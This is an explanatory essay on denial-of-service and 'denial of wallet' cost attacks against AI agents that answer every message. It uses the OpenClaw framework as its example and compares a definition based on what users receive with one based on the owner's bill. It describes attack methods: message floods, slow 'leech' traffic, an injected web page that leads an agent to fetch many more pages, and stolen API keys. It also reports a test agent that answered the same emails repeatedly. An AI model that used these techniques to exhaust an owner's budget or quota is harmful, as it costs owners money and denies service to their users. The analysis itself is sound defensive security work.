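# Denial-of-service and cost attacks on AI agents that answer every message

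## How an agent that answers every message uses its owner's resources

A denial-of-service attack prevents or delays the authorised use of a computer system. In the familiar kind, an attacker sends a website so many requests that ordinary visitors cannot load it. The term is less clearly defined for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, a memory and message channels such as email or chat, so that it can carry out a task over several steps. Some agents reply to anyone who writes to them. Each reply uses the resources of the agent's owner, the person or organisation that runs the agent, pays for it and may change its settings. The agent's authorised users are the owner and anyone the owner gives access to. Anyone else who can message the agent is an outside sender.

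An outside sender can spend the owner's money by emailing the agent, without breaking into anything. What the agent's software does between receiving the email and replying determines which resources it uses and how much of each.

OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents that people run on their own machines, is a good example because its developers document each step in handling a message. It is also popular. Singh, in *AgentMail is now an official OpenClaw plugin*, counted 386,000 stars (users' bookmarks) for the project on the code-hosting site GitHub, where it did not exist before November 2025. OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, connects email and chat channels to a language model. The model usually runs on the servers of a provider, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI that charges for its use.

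### The path of one email

Suppose a stranger writes two lines to an agent's public address, asking whether a product is in stock.

OpenClaw can receive email by several routes. The AgentMail plugin, which Singh's company makes, starts an agent run for each accepted message and sends the reply in the same thread. It stores the message before acknowledging receipt, so that a restart does not lose it. Other routes read mail but don't send it. The *IMAP email trigger* watches an existing mailbox and starts a separate session for each allowed message. The *Gmail PubSub triggers* can start up to 200 such runs from one batch of emails. On every route, receiving a message takes only some disk space and a moment of processing before a model reads it.

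The email may then have to wait. OpenClaw sorts messages into sessions, each a conversation with its own saved history. Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Command queue*, each session has one run at a time, and several sessions can run at once, up to a shared limit of at least eight by default. A message that arrives while its session is busy joins the current run if that run can accept it, and otherwise waits. If more than twenty messages are waiting in a session, the software drops the oldest and later gives the model short summaries of them, so even a dropped message can cost the owner a little.

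Who has to wait for the agent depends on how it is set to assign messages to sessions. By default, direct messages from every channel go into one shared session, according to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*. This suits a single owner who switches between a phone and a laptop, but the developers advise a separate session for each sender if several people can write to the agent.

When the run starts, the gateway assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read on this call. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), an outside analysis of OpenClaw's security, lists chat history, permitted tools and "skills" (instructions for particular jobs) among the context's parts. OpenClaw's *Token use and costs* gives a fuller list, which includes the agent's standing instructions, a profile of its user, its long-term memory file and any attachments.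 By default, the instruction and memory files alone can run to 60,000 characters. Providers measure text in tokens, each a short word or part of one. English averages about four characters per token, so those files can take up about 15,000 tokens, while the stranger's two lines take up perhaps forty. On a first message, then, nearly all the text the owner pays for can be the owner's own.

The larger costs begin when the gateway sends the context to the provider. The model produces either a reply or a request to use a tool. The provider charges for the text the model reads and the text it writes, and counts the call against the account's quota.

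To check whether the product is in stock, the model may call a file search tool and then a tool that fetches a web page. The gateway runs each tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Using two tools in sequence therefore takes three model calls, and each call includes any earlier tool results. A single result may take up 16,000 characters of context on a model with a small window and 64,000 on one with a window of 200,000 tokens or more. The tools run on the owner's machine or use an outside service, which may have its own charges and limits.

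OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the developers' account of a run from start to finish, explains that a direct request requires an answer by default. The model can output a marker to stay silent, but when an answer is required, the software treats the marker as empty output and the sender is still due a reply. If the model has used its tools and stopped without writing one, the gateway can call the model again to get it. This default benefits senders, including those whose messages deserve no answer.

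Finally, OpenClaw saves the transcript to disk, and the agent may also write notes to its memory files. When a conversation nears the model's context limit, the software replaces the older messages with a summary. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that this changes only what the model sees, and the full history stays on disk. A note in the long-term memory file has a more lasting effect, because the gateway normally adds that file to the context of later runs. A stranger's question can therefore keep adding a little to the owner's costs after the stranger has left, and a long conversation tends to cost more per message than a short one.

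### Money, quota, time and space

Four resources can run out along this path: money, the provider's quota, processing time, and space, either on disk or in the context.

Money is the easiest to count. Providers quote prices in dollars per million tokens, with separate rates for input (what the model reads) and output (what it writes). Many also offer a cache. If the opening part of the context matches that of a recent call, the provider can reuse its earlier work and charge a lower rate for that part. OpenClaw accordingly estimates the cost of a call from four token counts, each multiplied by its own price:

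cost = (input × input price + output × output price + cache reads × read price + cache writes × write price) ÷ 1,000,000

"Input" in this sum means only fresh text, outside the cache. On Anthropic's models, reading from the cache costs much less than fresh input, but writing to it costs more, and the cached text expires after a set time. Caching therefore saves the most when calls with the same opening text come close together.

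At hypothetical prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, an uncached call that reads 15,000 tokens and writes 500 costs 3.5 cents, including 3 cents for input. A run with several tool calls incurs several such charges. Some models also have higher rates for long inputs. For example, OpenAI charges a higher rate for the entire request when the input to GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 exceeds 272,000 tokens. OpenClaw limits the context to that size by default for direct use of those models.

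An owner can limit the bill with a spending cap, which stops the agent's model calls once spending reaches a set amount. Teams that use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can limit a workspace's total spending, according to Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*. Developers who build their own agents on the same software can set cost limits in the program, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*.

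An owner with plenty of money can still run out of quota. Providers set rate limits, which cap the number of requests or tokens in a given period, and they refuse or delay requests over the limit. Some plans instead include an allowance that refills at intervals. OpenClaw can show how much of the current allowance remains for a dozen providers and plans. When the agent uses one account for everybody, a stranger's email and the owner's urgent request draw on the same allowance.

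Processing time includes both the time a run occupies its session and the machine's capacity for parallel runs. By default, OpenClaw aborts a run after 48 hours, though it gives up on a request to a cloud-hosted model if no part of a response arrives for two minutes. The 48-hour limit makes sense for an owner who assigns a big job in the evening, but it also applies to big jobs from other people unless the owner lowers it.

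Messages from strangers use up storage and space in the agent's context. Transcripts, attachments and memory files accumulate on disk until someone deletes them, and the mailbox has its own limit. The context holds a limited number of tokens, so text from strangers leaves less room for the owner's instructions and history. For example, OpenClaw by default passes on at most 20,000 characters of the memory file, so notes about strangers can take up space needed for the owner's notes.

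### Who gets an answer

How much of this an outsider can reach depends on whom the owner lets in.

The most restricted design is an agent that answers only its owner. Its list of accepted senders contains only the owner's addresses. Singh gives the example of an owner who forwards an email thread from a phone, asks for a draft reply and gets it back in the same thread. The AgentMail plugin refuses every sender until the owner adds one.

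An agent can also answer a group of approved senders. OpenClaw does this by default for direct messages through "pairing", in which an unknown sender receives a code and the agent ignores that person until the owner approves the request. Codes expire after an hour, and each channel can have at most three pending requests. Owners can instead write the list by hand, and for email OpenClaw accepts entries that cover everyone at a domain, such as a company's whole staff. Membership of a private chat room can also serve as approval. The developers consider it normal for any member of a team or family room to be able to call on the agent.

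In both designs, the software checks the sender before it calls the model, so a refused email uses no tokens, though it still takes up room in the mailbox.

The open design, in which the agent answers everyone, lacks that protection. In OpenClaw, the owner must choose this design explicitly by adding an asterisk, which means "anyone", to the list of accepted senders.

There are good reasons to let an agent answer everyone, because some jobs consist of answering strangers. Many of a shop's customers have never written to it before, and a support desk would serve them poorly if each had to wait for approval before asking about a late parcel. Singh, who sells email accounts for agents, lists support queues among the things an agent can reach by email and not by chat, along with invoices, calendar invitations and other agents. Senders also don't need anything new to use email. Nous Research's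 *Email Setup* makes this point about another agent, Hermes, which replies in the thread to mail from ordinary accounts. A shared assistant for a large club or an open-source project may also need to answer everyone, because the membership changes faster than anybody wants to update a list.

In these cases the people who write in are often the people the agent is meant to serve. A customer who asks a support agent about a parcel is an authorised user, even if the owner has never heard of that customer, but someone who writes to the same address for free homework help is not. The software can seldom distinguish the two by the sender's address alone, so the owner usually has to pay for the model to read enough of the message to find out.

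### A trial with live agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of such agents in February 2026. The researchers ran six OpenClaw agents, four using the model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage, and the agents had live email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers who were permitted to misuse the agents wrote to them, some with ordinary requests and some trying to break them. The agents answered routine email themselves and referred doubtful messages to their owners. This took several days to set up. The paper reports that an agent instructed to check email and respond when appropriate answered the same messages repeatedly until the researchers restricted it to unread mail. The paper presents eleven case studies, two of them directly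 about the use of the owner's resources. The case studies show that certain failures can happen, but not how often, which the researchers did not set out to measure. The agents were also more open to outsiders than OpenClaw's developers recommend, and the significance of that choice is disputed.

An agent can appear to work normally, staying online and answering every message, while outsiders use up the money, quota, time and space that its owner provided for other purposes. Has the owner then suffered a denial of service?

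## The view that denial is judged by what the authorised user receives

On this view, a denial of service occurs when other people's use of an agent keeps its authorised users, the people it exists to serve, from getting adequate answers in time. This can happen even if the agent never goes offline. If they do get such answers, there is no denial of service, however many strangers the agent also answers. Computer-security researchers developed this view in the 1980s for time-sharing systems, in which many people used one machine at once.

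### Gligor's maximum waiting time

Virgil Gligor, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a general definition of denial of service in *A Note on the Denial-of-Service Problem* (1983). Security research at the time was mostly about keeping information secret, and few practitioners considered denial of service a security problem. Yu and Gligor (1988) stated the definition in full in *A Formal Specification and Verification Method*. Under this definition, one group of authorised users denies service to another when it makes a specified service unavailable to them for longer than the "intended (and advertised)" waiting time.

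Under this definition, a denial can occur only when people share a service and can expect it within some waiting time. If the waiting time were zero, nobody would ever wait for anybody else and the service would in effect be private, while an infinite waiting time would mean that the service was promised to no one.

Gligor traced every case to what he called interuser dependency, in which one user gets proper service only if another behaves properly. Some dependencies are legitimate, such as that between two people who knowingly edit the same file. Others arise between users who have nothing to do with each other. For example, one program may use up a resource and make every other program wait until it releases some. Yu and Gligor report that the most common sources of such dependencies are missing quotas, quotas that users can get around, and poor handling of exhausted quotas. An owner and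 a stranger who write to the same agent about unrelated matters depend on each other in this way when the agent serves both from one provider account.

Yu and Gligor also rejected basing a practical definition of denial of service on system crashes. A crash need not deny anyone service, because another machine on the network may finish the job in time. Service can also fail for some users without a crash, and few systems define precisely what a crash is. They add that people outside the affected group may not be able to see a denial, so it isn't enough to rely on the system's operators to notice. An agent's owner who checks only that the software is running may miss a denial for the same reason.

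The 1988 wording doesn't cover a stranger who attacks an agent, because it requires authorised users on both sides. The version that students learn today does. According to UC Davis' *Lecture 8, April 15* (2026), from a course on computer security, the group that causes the denial consists of users with access to the service, whether or not the security policy grants it, so it includes anyone whose email reaches the agent. The lecture also assumes that there would be enough resources if the other users were absent. If an agent would have been too slow even without them, the problem is inadequate resources rather than denial of service.

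### From "eventually" to a deadline

Yu and Gligor assumed only a finite waiting time, meaning that every user gets the service eventually. This is a weak guarantee, because an agent that took two months to answer a question would satisfy it.

*A resource allocation model for denial of service* (Millen, 1992) describes a "protection base", a component that controls who gets which resources and enforces a waiting-time policy for well-behaved programs. The policy can require only that waits be finite, as in Yu and Gligor's work, or it can be stricter and set a maximum wait. Millen also suggests probabilistic policies. For example, an agent's owner might promise that it will start on 95 of every 100 requests within two minutes.

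The UC Davis lecture writes the finite and maximum policies in logical notation. Let T(p) be the time at which the allocation of resources to program p last changed, and let a prime mark the value in a later state of the system:

finite: for every p and every state, there is a later state in which p is running and T′(p) ≥ T(p)

maximum: there is a number M such that, for every p and every state, there is a later state in which p is running and 0 < T′(p) − T(p) ≤ M

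In the maximum policy, M comes before "every p and every state", so a single limit has to hold for all users under all conditions, including an attack, and a good average does not satisfy the policy.

The lecture then calculates such a limit for a simple system in which n programs use one processor. Each program keeps its resources until it has finished, and then the next one starts. One full round takes at most

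n × [tₐ + ⌊H/d + 1⌋ × (q + t_c) + t_d]

Here H is the longest time any program needs a resource, d is the least progress it makes in one turn on the processor, and q is the length of a turn. The overheads are tₐ for allocating resources, t_c for assigning the processor, and t_d for releasing everything at the end. The wait has a limit only because H and n, the number of jobs in line, are both limited. An agent that answers everyone lets outsiders raise n, and a generous time limit on each run raises H. The owner can promise a maximum wait only by limiting both or by reserving some capacity for authorised users.

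Fair queueing doesn't solve the problem either, because a program can wait its turn, take a resource and never give it back. Yu and Gligor therefore require "user agreements", which are rules for using the service, such as a requirement to release any resource taken. Yu and Gligor (1990) argue in *A specification and verification method for preventing denial of service*, the journal version of their work, that without such agreements nobody can demonstrate that a system prevents denial, even if access to it is demonstrably fair. They had found that the service generally cannot enforce these agreements by itself. This is a problem for an agent with a public address, because the strangers who write to it haven't agreed to anything.

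In *A Formal Framework and Evaluation Method for Network Denial of Service*, Catherine Meadows of the US Naval Research Laboratory found a similar difficulty on networks. She points out that in many attacks the sender ties up resources before the two sides have established who they are, so the access controls that Gligor and Millen recommended cannot be relied on. These are serious problems for preventing denial of service, but they don't change what counts as denial of service.

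A standard network attack shows how the definitions apply to a machine that keeps running. Two computers open an internet connection by exchanging three messages. After the second, the receiving computer records the half-open connection and waits for the third. An attacker can start many connections and never send the third message, until the table of records is full and the computer discards legitimate visitors' attempts to connect. UC Davis' *Lecture 9, April 17* (2026) applies both models to this attack. The third message never comes, so the wait isn't finite, and it also exceeds the maximum, which is the time-out for pending connections. Denial of service can therefore occur under either model. The lecture also describes attacks that arrive in short bursts and may only slow the target down, and notes that this "may be enough of a denial of service".

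### Wrong answers and selective failures

A prompt reply can still be useless. Roger Needham, a British computer scientist, examined this problem in *Denial of Service: An Example* (1994), using a burglar alarm in a bank vault. A controller in the vault (the client) sends messages over a network to the alarm company's server. Needham argues that the denial to guard against is denial to the customer, not to the client. A burglar might replace the controller with a lookalike that always reports that all is well. Every message would still arrive on time, but the customer would have no protection.

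Yu and Gligor likewise count it as a denial when some users cause others to receive incorrect service. An agent's owner can therefore be denied service even when the agent answers quickly, if outsiders' messages have made the answer wrong or incomplete. If the agent makes a mistake without anyone else's involvement, it is unreliable, but its owner hasn't been denied service.

Needham also distinguishes attacks on everyone from attacks on one customer. Blowing up the alarm company's server stops the service for all its customers, and the company will certainly notice, but cutting off a single vault is more insidious. The Software Engineering Institute's *1997 Tech Tip* also lists attempts to stop one particular person from using a service as examples of denial-of-service attacks. An agent that answers five hundred strangers in a day could therefore still deny service to its owner.

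The Institute reserves the term "attack" for explicit attempts to keep legitimate users out, and points out that not every outage results from one. For the user, whether service has been denied doesn't depend on motive. One definition in ATIS's *denial of service (DoS)*, a telecommunications glossary, covers accidental as well as malicious causes. If a television programme mentions a small shop and ten thousand curious viewers write to its agent, regular customers may be unable to get an answer in time, and so suffer a denial of service even though nobody has attacked the shop.

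### The official definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *denial of service (DoS)* gives as its main definition preventing authorised access to resources or delaying time-critical operations. "Time-critical" may mean milliseconds or hours, depending on the service. An attack can meet either part of this definition without taking the system offline.

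NIST also lists a broader definition, which covers delays to a system's operations and functions even when those are not time-critical. Read literally, it would count almost any slowdown as a denial of service. The narrower definition is more useful for agents, because people give them both urgent jobs and jobs that can wait.

Security analysts also need to say how bad a loss of service is, and many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The score depends partly on the flaw's effect on availability, for which FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) defines three grades. The agent examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the standard.

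| Grade | Effect on availability | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | No impact | Strangers write, and authorised users notice no difference |
| Low | Reduced performance or interruptions, with no direct, serious consequence | Answers to routine questions take a few minutes longer |
| High | Total loss, or a partial loss with a direct, serious consequence | The agent answers nobody, or it misses the one request that mattered |

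Reduced performance is normally rated Low, but a partial loss of availability is rated High if its consequence is direct and serious. FIRST's example is an attacker who cannot disturb existing connections but can prevent new ones. An older version of the scale, reproduced in CERT/CC's *Availability Impact to the Vulnerable System*, had a middle grade called Partial for considerable lag or interruptions. Its example was a flood that let only a few connections to a group of web servers succeed.

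The organisation that uses the software can then adjust the score according to how much it depends on the system being available, so the same flaw can be more severe for a hospital than for a hobbyist. If the organisation doesn't specify how much it depends on the system, the standard defaults to the worst case.

CVSS supports the user-centred view only indirectly. It rates flaws in software and doesn't define denial of service, and an agent that answers strangers because its owner told it to may have no flaw to rate. Still, CVSS also has to grade cases where a system is up but working badly, and like the user-centred view, it bases the grade on the consequences.

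### The test for an agent

On this view, other people's messages to an agent caused a denial of service if the authorised user did not get an adequate answer within the time the task allowed, but would have got one without those messages.

Suppose a shop's agent usually replies within a minute, but a flood of irrelevant messages is delaying every reply by ten minutes. Two customers write at 4:50 pm. One is thinking of buying a jumper at the weekend and asks whether it comes in green. The answer arrives at 5:01 and is just as useful to her as it would have been at 4:51. The other has noticed that his parcel is going to his old flat and asks the agent to correct the address. The van leaves at 5:00, before the agent reads his message, and the parcel goes to the wrong place.

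The agent was online and answered both customers after the same delay, but only the first received the service. A log of uptime and replies would show no difference between the two cases, so the owner would have to know what each customer needed and by when. If the second customer had written at 4:59:30, the agent would probably have missed the van on a quiet day as well, and the flood would not be the cause.

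### When nobody has stated a deadline

Few owners write down how long their agent may take, so the test can seem to have no definite limit to apply. Yu and Gligor recognised this problem in 1988, observing that designers of real-time systems typically stated a maximum wait but designers of ordinary time-sharing systems rarely did.

The task often implies the missing deadline. The shop didn't need a written policy to make it clear that a change of address was needed before the van left. If the task has no deadline, the agent's usual performance is a reasonable guide. If it normally replies within a minute and now takes six hours, people who relied on it can fairly complain.

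The test gives no firm answer on whether two hours is too long when an owner asks for a summary of some articles "when you get a chance". An owner annoyed about a flood could pick a deadline afterwards that makes any delay a denial. Gligor's definition partly guards against this, because the waiting time has to be advertised as well as intended. Customers of Needham's alarm company also have insurers who want to know in advance what it will provide, but most people who run an agent have no such insurer.

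An owner who sets a maximum wait can also detect denials. Yu and Gligor suggest starting a timer with each request, set to the maximum wait plus the longest time the service should take. If the owner allows two minutes of waiting and eight minutes of work, an alert after ten minutes lets the owner know that something has gone wrong, but not whether strangers caused it.

So the line is vague mainly where owners haven't defined it clearly. Many useful concepts have borderline cases, and this one is clear enough in the case of the parcel.

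### A bill that nobody notices

The other objection is harder to answer. Suppose strangers' messages add $300 to the owner's bill over a month, while every authorised user gets good answers on time. The owner finds out when the invoice arrives. By the user-centred test, no denial of service took place.

Now suppose the owner had set a spending cap, and the strangers' $300 used it up on the 20th. Authorised users would then get nothing until the owner raised the cap or the month ended, which is clearly a denial of service. The strangers did the same thing in both cases, but on this view only the more careful owner, who set a cap, suffered a denial of service.

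A defender of the test can reply that the two owners suffered different harms. One lost money, and the other also lost ten days of service. The older literature supports separating financial loss from loss of service. Yu and Gligor say users may care about the cost of a service but call it "not directly related to the denial-of-service problem", and FIRST places monetary losses outside the scope of CVSS. Yu and Gligor also argue that denial of service would persist even if technology cost nothing, because people would still have to share services. Similarly, if an agent's model calls were free, a flood of messages from strangers could still delay its owner's urgent request.

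But these definitions come from a setting in which a greedy user mainly made other users wait. A stranger who writes to an agent can cost its owner money with every message, long before anyone has to wait. The user-centred test detects that loss only once it interrupts the service, which may be too late to help the owner much. Some security researchers therefore treat the bill itself as the harm and call such attacks "denial of wallet".

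## The view that running up the bill is itself a denial of service

On this view, an outsider who uses up the money that keeps an agent running denies service as much as one who ties up a server. Every authorised user may still get a prompt answer, but the outsider is spending money the owner set aside for those users.

The idea predates AI agents and comes from cloud computing, in which companies rent computing capacity as needed instead of buying machines.

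### Economic denial of sustainability

In January 2009, computer-security bloggers were discussing "economic denial of sustainability" (EDoS), a term coined by Christofer Hoff, chief security architect at Unisys. SensePost's *EDoS is the new DDoS ?* (2009) credits Hoff's blog with the term and adds that SensePost had written briefly about the idea in 2007. Cohen's *Cloud Attack* (2009) brought EDoS to a discussion group for people who built cloud systems. Cohen described an attacker who tries to make the cloud so expensive that the victim can no longer afford to use it. Amazon liked to cite its customer Animoto as an example of how easily rented capacity could grow with demand. Cohen asked what would have happened if half of Animoto's traffic had come from one upset customer who wanted to exhaust its funds.

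The attack's effect depends on how the victim pays for capacity. Perils of Parallel (2009), a computing blog, compared a sudden rush of requests with a slow trickle. On a website that runs on its owner's machines, a trickle mostly uses idle capacity, and real visitors wait very slightly longer. The blogger thought nobody would bother with such an attack. In the cloud, the same trickle adds to the bill and reduces the savings that made renting attractive. The blogger believed this was the attack Hoff had in mind. A sudden rush is easier to stop, because the owner can require a person's approval before capacity grows by more than a set percentage.

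Several members of Cohen's group replied that the problem was old. One of them, Bert Armijo, recalled that hackers used to punish companies for bad customer support by advertising their toll-free sales numbers as free sex lines. The calls blocked the lines and presumably raised the companies' phone bills, since companies pay for calls to their toll-free numbers. Hoff agreed that the idea was "not particularly new" but thought it still deserved attention. He wrote that Yahoo, Amazon and eBay had long dealt with such traffic, but that most businesses lacked their resources and expected the cloud provider to handle it.

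Roland Dobbins, writing on a mailing list for network operators, objected to the term EDoS. He argued that every flood costs its victim money, so EDoS was "a distinction without a difference". Donelan (2009), in *Pros and Cons of Cloud Computing in dealing with DDoS*, answered, partly in jest, that the victim could solve the economic problem by negotiating a contract under which the provider didn't charge for attack traffic. The provider would then bear the risk and still have to deal with the flood. The same traffic can therefore be a financial problem for one customer and not for another, depending on what they have agreed to pay for.

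By 2011 the attack also had a plausible criminal use. Route Fifty's *Could a new breed of DOS attacks make the cloud unaffordable?* (2011) described how an attacker who could not easily crash a cloud server might threaten to drive up the victim's costs and demand payment to stop.

### Denial of wallet

Serverless computing, a later form of cloud computing, ties the bill even more closely to use. A developer uploads a small program, known as a function, and the cloud platform runs it whenever a request arrives. The platform starts as many copies as the requests need and charges for the time they run.

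Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) believed their paper, *Denial of Wallet*, was the first academic analysis of attacks on this kind of billing. They define denial of wallet as deliberately and continually triggering functions in large numbers so that the inflated bills exhaust the victim's finances. Earlier writers had called it a "financial exhaustion attack" or "denial of capital".

Nobody had publicly recorded such an attack at the time, and trying one on a commercial platform would have cost money. The researchers therefore set up their own serverless platform on one desktop computer, used three others as attackers, and wrote a program that calculated what four commercial platforms would have charged. In one test, a single attacking computer triggered more than 130,000 function runs in an hour. Limiting the requests from each sender contained that attack, so the researchers proposed a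 slower "leech" attack, in which each computer sends requests at a rate low enough to pass for normal traffic and keeps doing so for months.

They calculated the cost for a function that takes about three seconds to shrink a large photograph. If 1,000 hijacked computers each sent 2,000 requests an hour, the function's owner would owe roughly $40,000 after a month, for about 1.4 billion requests. A model call can cost far more than a function run. At 3.5 cents each, the price of the 15,000-token call in the earlier example, an attacker could run up the same bill with about 1.1 million calls, which is some 26 a minute and less than a thousandth of the requests.

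Kelly and colleagues also imagined a motive. A rival gradually increases fake use of a startup's service. The startup pays the growing bills, mistakes the traffic for success and perhaps borrows money to expand. Then the rival stops, and the startup is left with debts and few customers. The researchers suggested that an attacker would do best to continue for one to six months, because the victim is more likely to discover the attack when someone examines its finances.

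They treated denial of wallet and denial of service as separate threats, however, the first aimed at the victim's finances and the second at the service. They did note that limits on use can turn the first into the second. Later researchers have disagreed about whether denial of wallet is a kind of denial of service. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) describes the attacks as doing financial damage without disrupting availability. *Detection of Compromised Functions in a Serverless Cloud Environment* (2024) lists them under attacks on availability, on the grounds that, like any other denial-of-service attack, they exhaust a resource, in this case the cloud administrator's computing budget.

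### When money is the resource that runs out

On a machine with fixed capacity, a flood of requests uses up processing time or memory, and users notice the delay. If capacity expands automatically, the flood no longer causes a delay, but the platform charges for the extra capacity, so the owner's money runs out first. The argument for calling this a denial of service is that it would be odd for the same flood to stop being one just because the owner had started renting capacity.

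*Denial of Service*, part of an independent threat model for OpenClaw, says, "Traditional DoS exhausts compute. AI-system DoS exhausts your wallet." It estimates that a model call costs between one cent and $10. It also notes that OpenClaw's pairing system limits who can write to the agent but not how much an approved person can send.

If an owner can no longer afford to run an agent, both the owner and the agent's users lose it. *Exploiting Kubernetes Autoscaling for Economic Denial of Sustainability* (Chamberlain, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who drains the target's funds in order to force it to withdraw the service. The paper studies Kubernetes, widely used software that can add computing capacity automatically as demand rises.

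Suppose a shop's agent brings in $500 a month in extra sales and saved work, and answering customers costs $200. Messages from strangers then add $350 to the monthly bill. The agent now costs $550, more than it is worth, so the owner switches it off. Customers can no longer get answers from it, even though the extra messages never made them wait.

Let V be the monthly value of the agent to its owner, C the cost of serving authorised users, and A the cost that outsiders add. The owner is better off without the agent when

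A > V − C

If B is the most the owner can spend in a month, the owner cannot keep the agent running all month when

A > B − C

In the shop's case, V − C is $300, so adding more than that to the bill makes the agent cost more than it is worth. A big company with a very profitable agent could pay the same $350 without considering a shutdown. Kelly and colleagues likewise expected small organisations to be the most likely targets.

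This is a good argument that a large enough bill can cause a denial of service, but it doesn't show that every unwanted charge is one. Someone who judges denial by what users receive could accept the whole example and say that the denial began on the day the owner switched the agent off. The two views disagree about the weeks before that, when the bill was growing and customers were still getting answers. Treating the growing bill as a denial of service has a practical advantage, because the owner can still do something about the harm at that stage. But this view needs a threshold, or else five dollars' worth of stray messages would count too. The point at which the agent stops being worth its cost is a reasonable choice, though few owners could say exactly where it is.

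### From "model denial of service" to "unbounded consumption"

OWASP, an open-source security community, publishes ranked lists of software risks, including one for applications built on large language models. That list's treatment of costs has changed considerably over three versions.

OWASP's original entry, *LLM04*, was titled "Model Denial of Service". It described an attacker who uses so many resources that service gets worse for everyone, and it mentioned high costs as a possible further effect. In one scenario that fits agents well, a tool collecting information to answer a harmless question finds text on a web page that leads it to request many more pages.

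For the 2025 list, OWASP replaced this entry with a broader one, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which covers applications that let users run the model excessively and without control. The possible results include denial of service, economic loss, worse service and theft of the model, which an attacker can copy by collecting enough of its answers. The entry lists denial of wallet as an example.

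OWASP grouped these attacks in the new category by their cause, as they all depend on the same kind of weakness. Many of the same defences also work against them, such as quotas and time-outs. The grouping does not imply that a large bill is itself a denial of service, since OWASP still lists economic loss and denial of service as separate results. The references in the entry's Japanese translation, *LLM10:2025 無制限の消費 (Unbounded Consumption)*, also separate the two, with links to the techniques "Denial of ML Service" and "Cost Harvesting" in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

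OWASP (2026) released the current list on 3 August 2026. Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a security-software company. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the categories in the same order. Invicti attributes the rise to a change of emphasis from denial of service to "cost asymmetry", in which an attacker triggers expensive computation while paying almost nothing. The entry now lists stolen credentials and manipulated workflows, along with specially written prompts, as ways to do this. According to the entry, limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, since a single request can be very expensive.

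The ranking mainly reflects expert concern, since a vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of it and incident data for the rest. The data came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in the September announcement by OWASP (2026) that this evidence had helped sharpen the priorities. However, it may include few cases of inflated bills, because an owner who pays for a flood of pointless messages has no obvious reason to report a software vulnerability, particularly if the agent did what its settings allowed.

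### Denial of tokens and the five-country guidance

In October 2026 the cyber-security agencies of the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published the guidance *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience*. *How to Manage SI Tokens* (gHale, 2026) summarises it for an industrial-security news site, which uses "SI" ("super intelligence") where the agencies use "AI". Organisations find token-based bills harder to predict than a fixed price per user.

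The agencies advise organisations to prepare for "denial-of-tokens" and "denial-of-wallet" attacks, for running out of tokens, and for degraded or unavailable AI services. Judging by the names, a denial-of-tokens attack would use up an organisation's available tokens, so that its own requests fail. In a denial-of-wallet attack, requests would continue to succeed, and the organisation would pay for the attacker's as well as its own.

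The effect of strangers' messages on an agent that answers email can depend on how its owner pays. The same messages may use up a fixed daily allowance or, if the owner pays for each token, only add to the bill.

The guidance also recommends deciding in advance which work gets tokens first, using three tiers: mission-critical, operational and productivity uses. A shop might put urgent address changes in the first tier, everyday questions about stock in the second, and drafts of its newsletter in the third. If tokens ran short, it would stop drafting newsletters first.

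These tiers rank tokens by the work they make possible, which fits the user-centred view better than the bill-centred one. A thousand tokens cost the same whatever they are used for, but losing them to a stranger matters a great deal if an urgent address change needed them and very little if they would have gone towards a newsletter. The agencies also take cost seriously, and recommend monitoring consumption and setting alerts for unusual activity. But "operational resilience" in the title refers to keeping essential work going, and they ask operators of critical infrastructure to plan for periods when AI services are less available.

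### Whether it is really theft

Critics of this view can argue that taking someone's money without interrupting their service is already called theft, or fraud if it involves deception, and that calling it a denial of service hides what happened.

Stolen credentials are the clearest example. A provider recognises a customer's software by a secret key or similar credential, and anyone who obtains it can use the models at the customer's expense. Security researchers call this "LLMjacking". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Google's security firm Mandiant, reports fraudulent cloud bills that cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars, and demand for such credentials on underground markets. A criminal who sells access to someone else's account has good reason to keep it working, since a blocked account is worth nothing to the buyer. The victim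 may therefore have full use of the service throughout and still face a ruinous bill, which is better described as theft than as denial of service.

One answer is that an act can be both theft and denial of service. A thief's model calls on a stolen key may use up a quota that the owner's agent needs. When the owner discovers the theft and cancels the key, every agent that relies on it stops until it has a new one. These are losses of service on the user-centred view too, so they don't show that the bill alone was a denial of service.

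Theft is a poor description of what happens to an agent that answers everyone. The sender doesn't need a stolen key, because the owner has set the agent to accept the message. Often the sender also gains nothing. In Kelly and colleagues' hypothetical example, a rival has no use for the function runs and only wants the startup to pay for them. Sending ten thousand pointless questions to a shop's agent is more like vandalism than theft. A person who uses the same agent for free homework help comes closer to stealing, because they get something of value that the owner didn't mean to give them.

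So the objection is convincing for stolen credentials and weaker for floods of messages. But even if a flood isn't theft, that doesn't make it a denial of service, because it can cost the operator money while the service stays available.

### Bills with no attacker

Owners can also run up enormous bills without an attacker. In the 2009 discussion of EDoS, Armijo cited a claim from a recent speech that software errors caused most of the cases in which Amazon's cloud customers launched large numbers of machines. He suggested that faulty code with access to enormous resources might be the greater danger.

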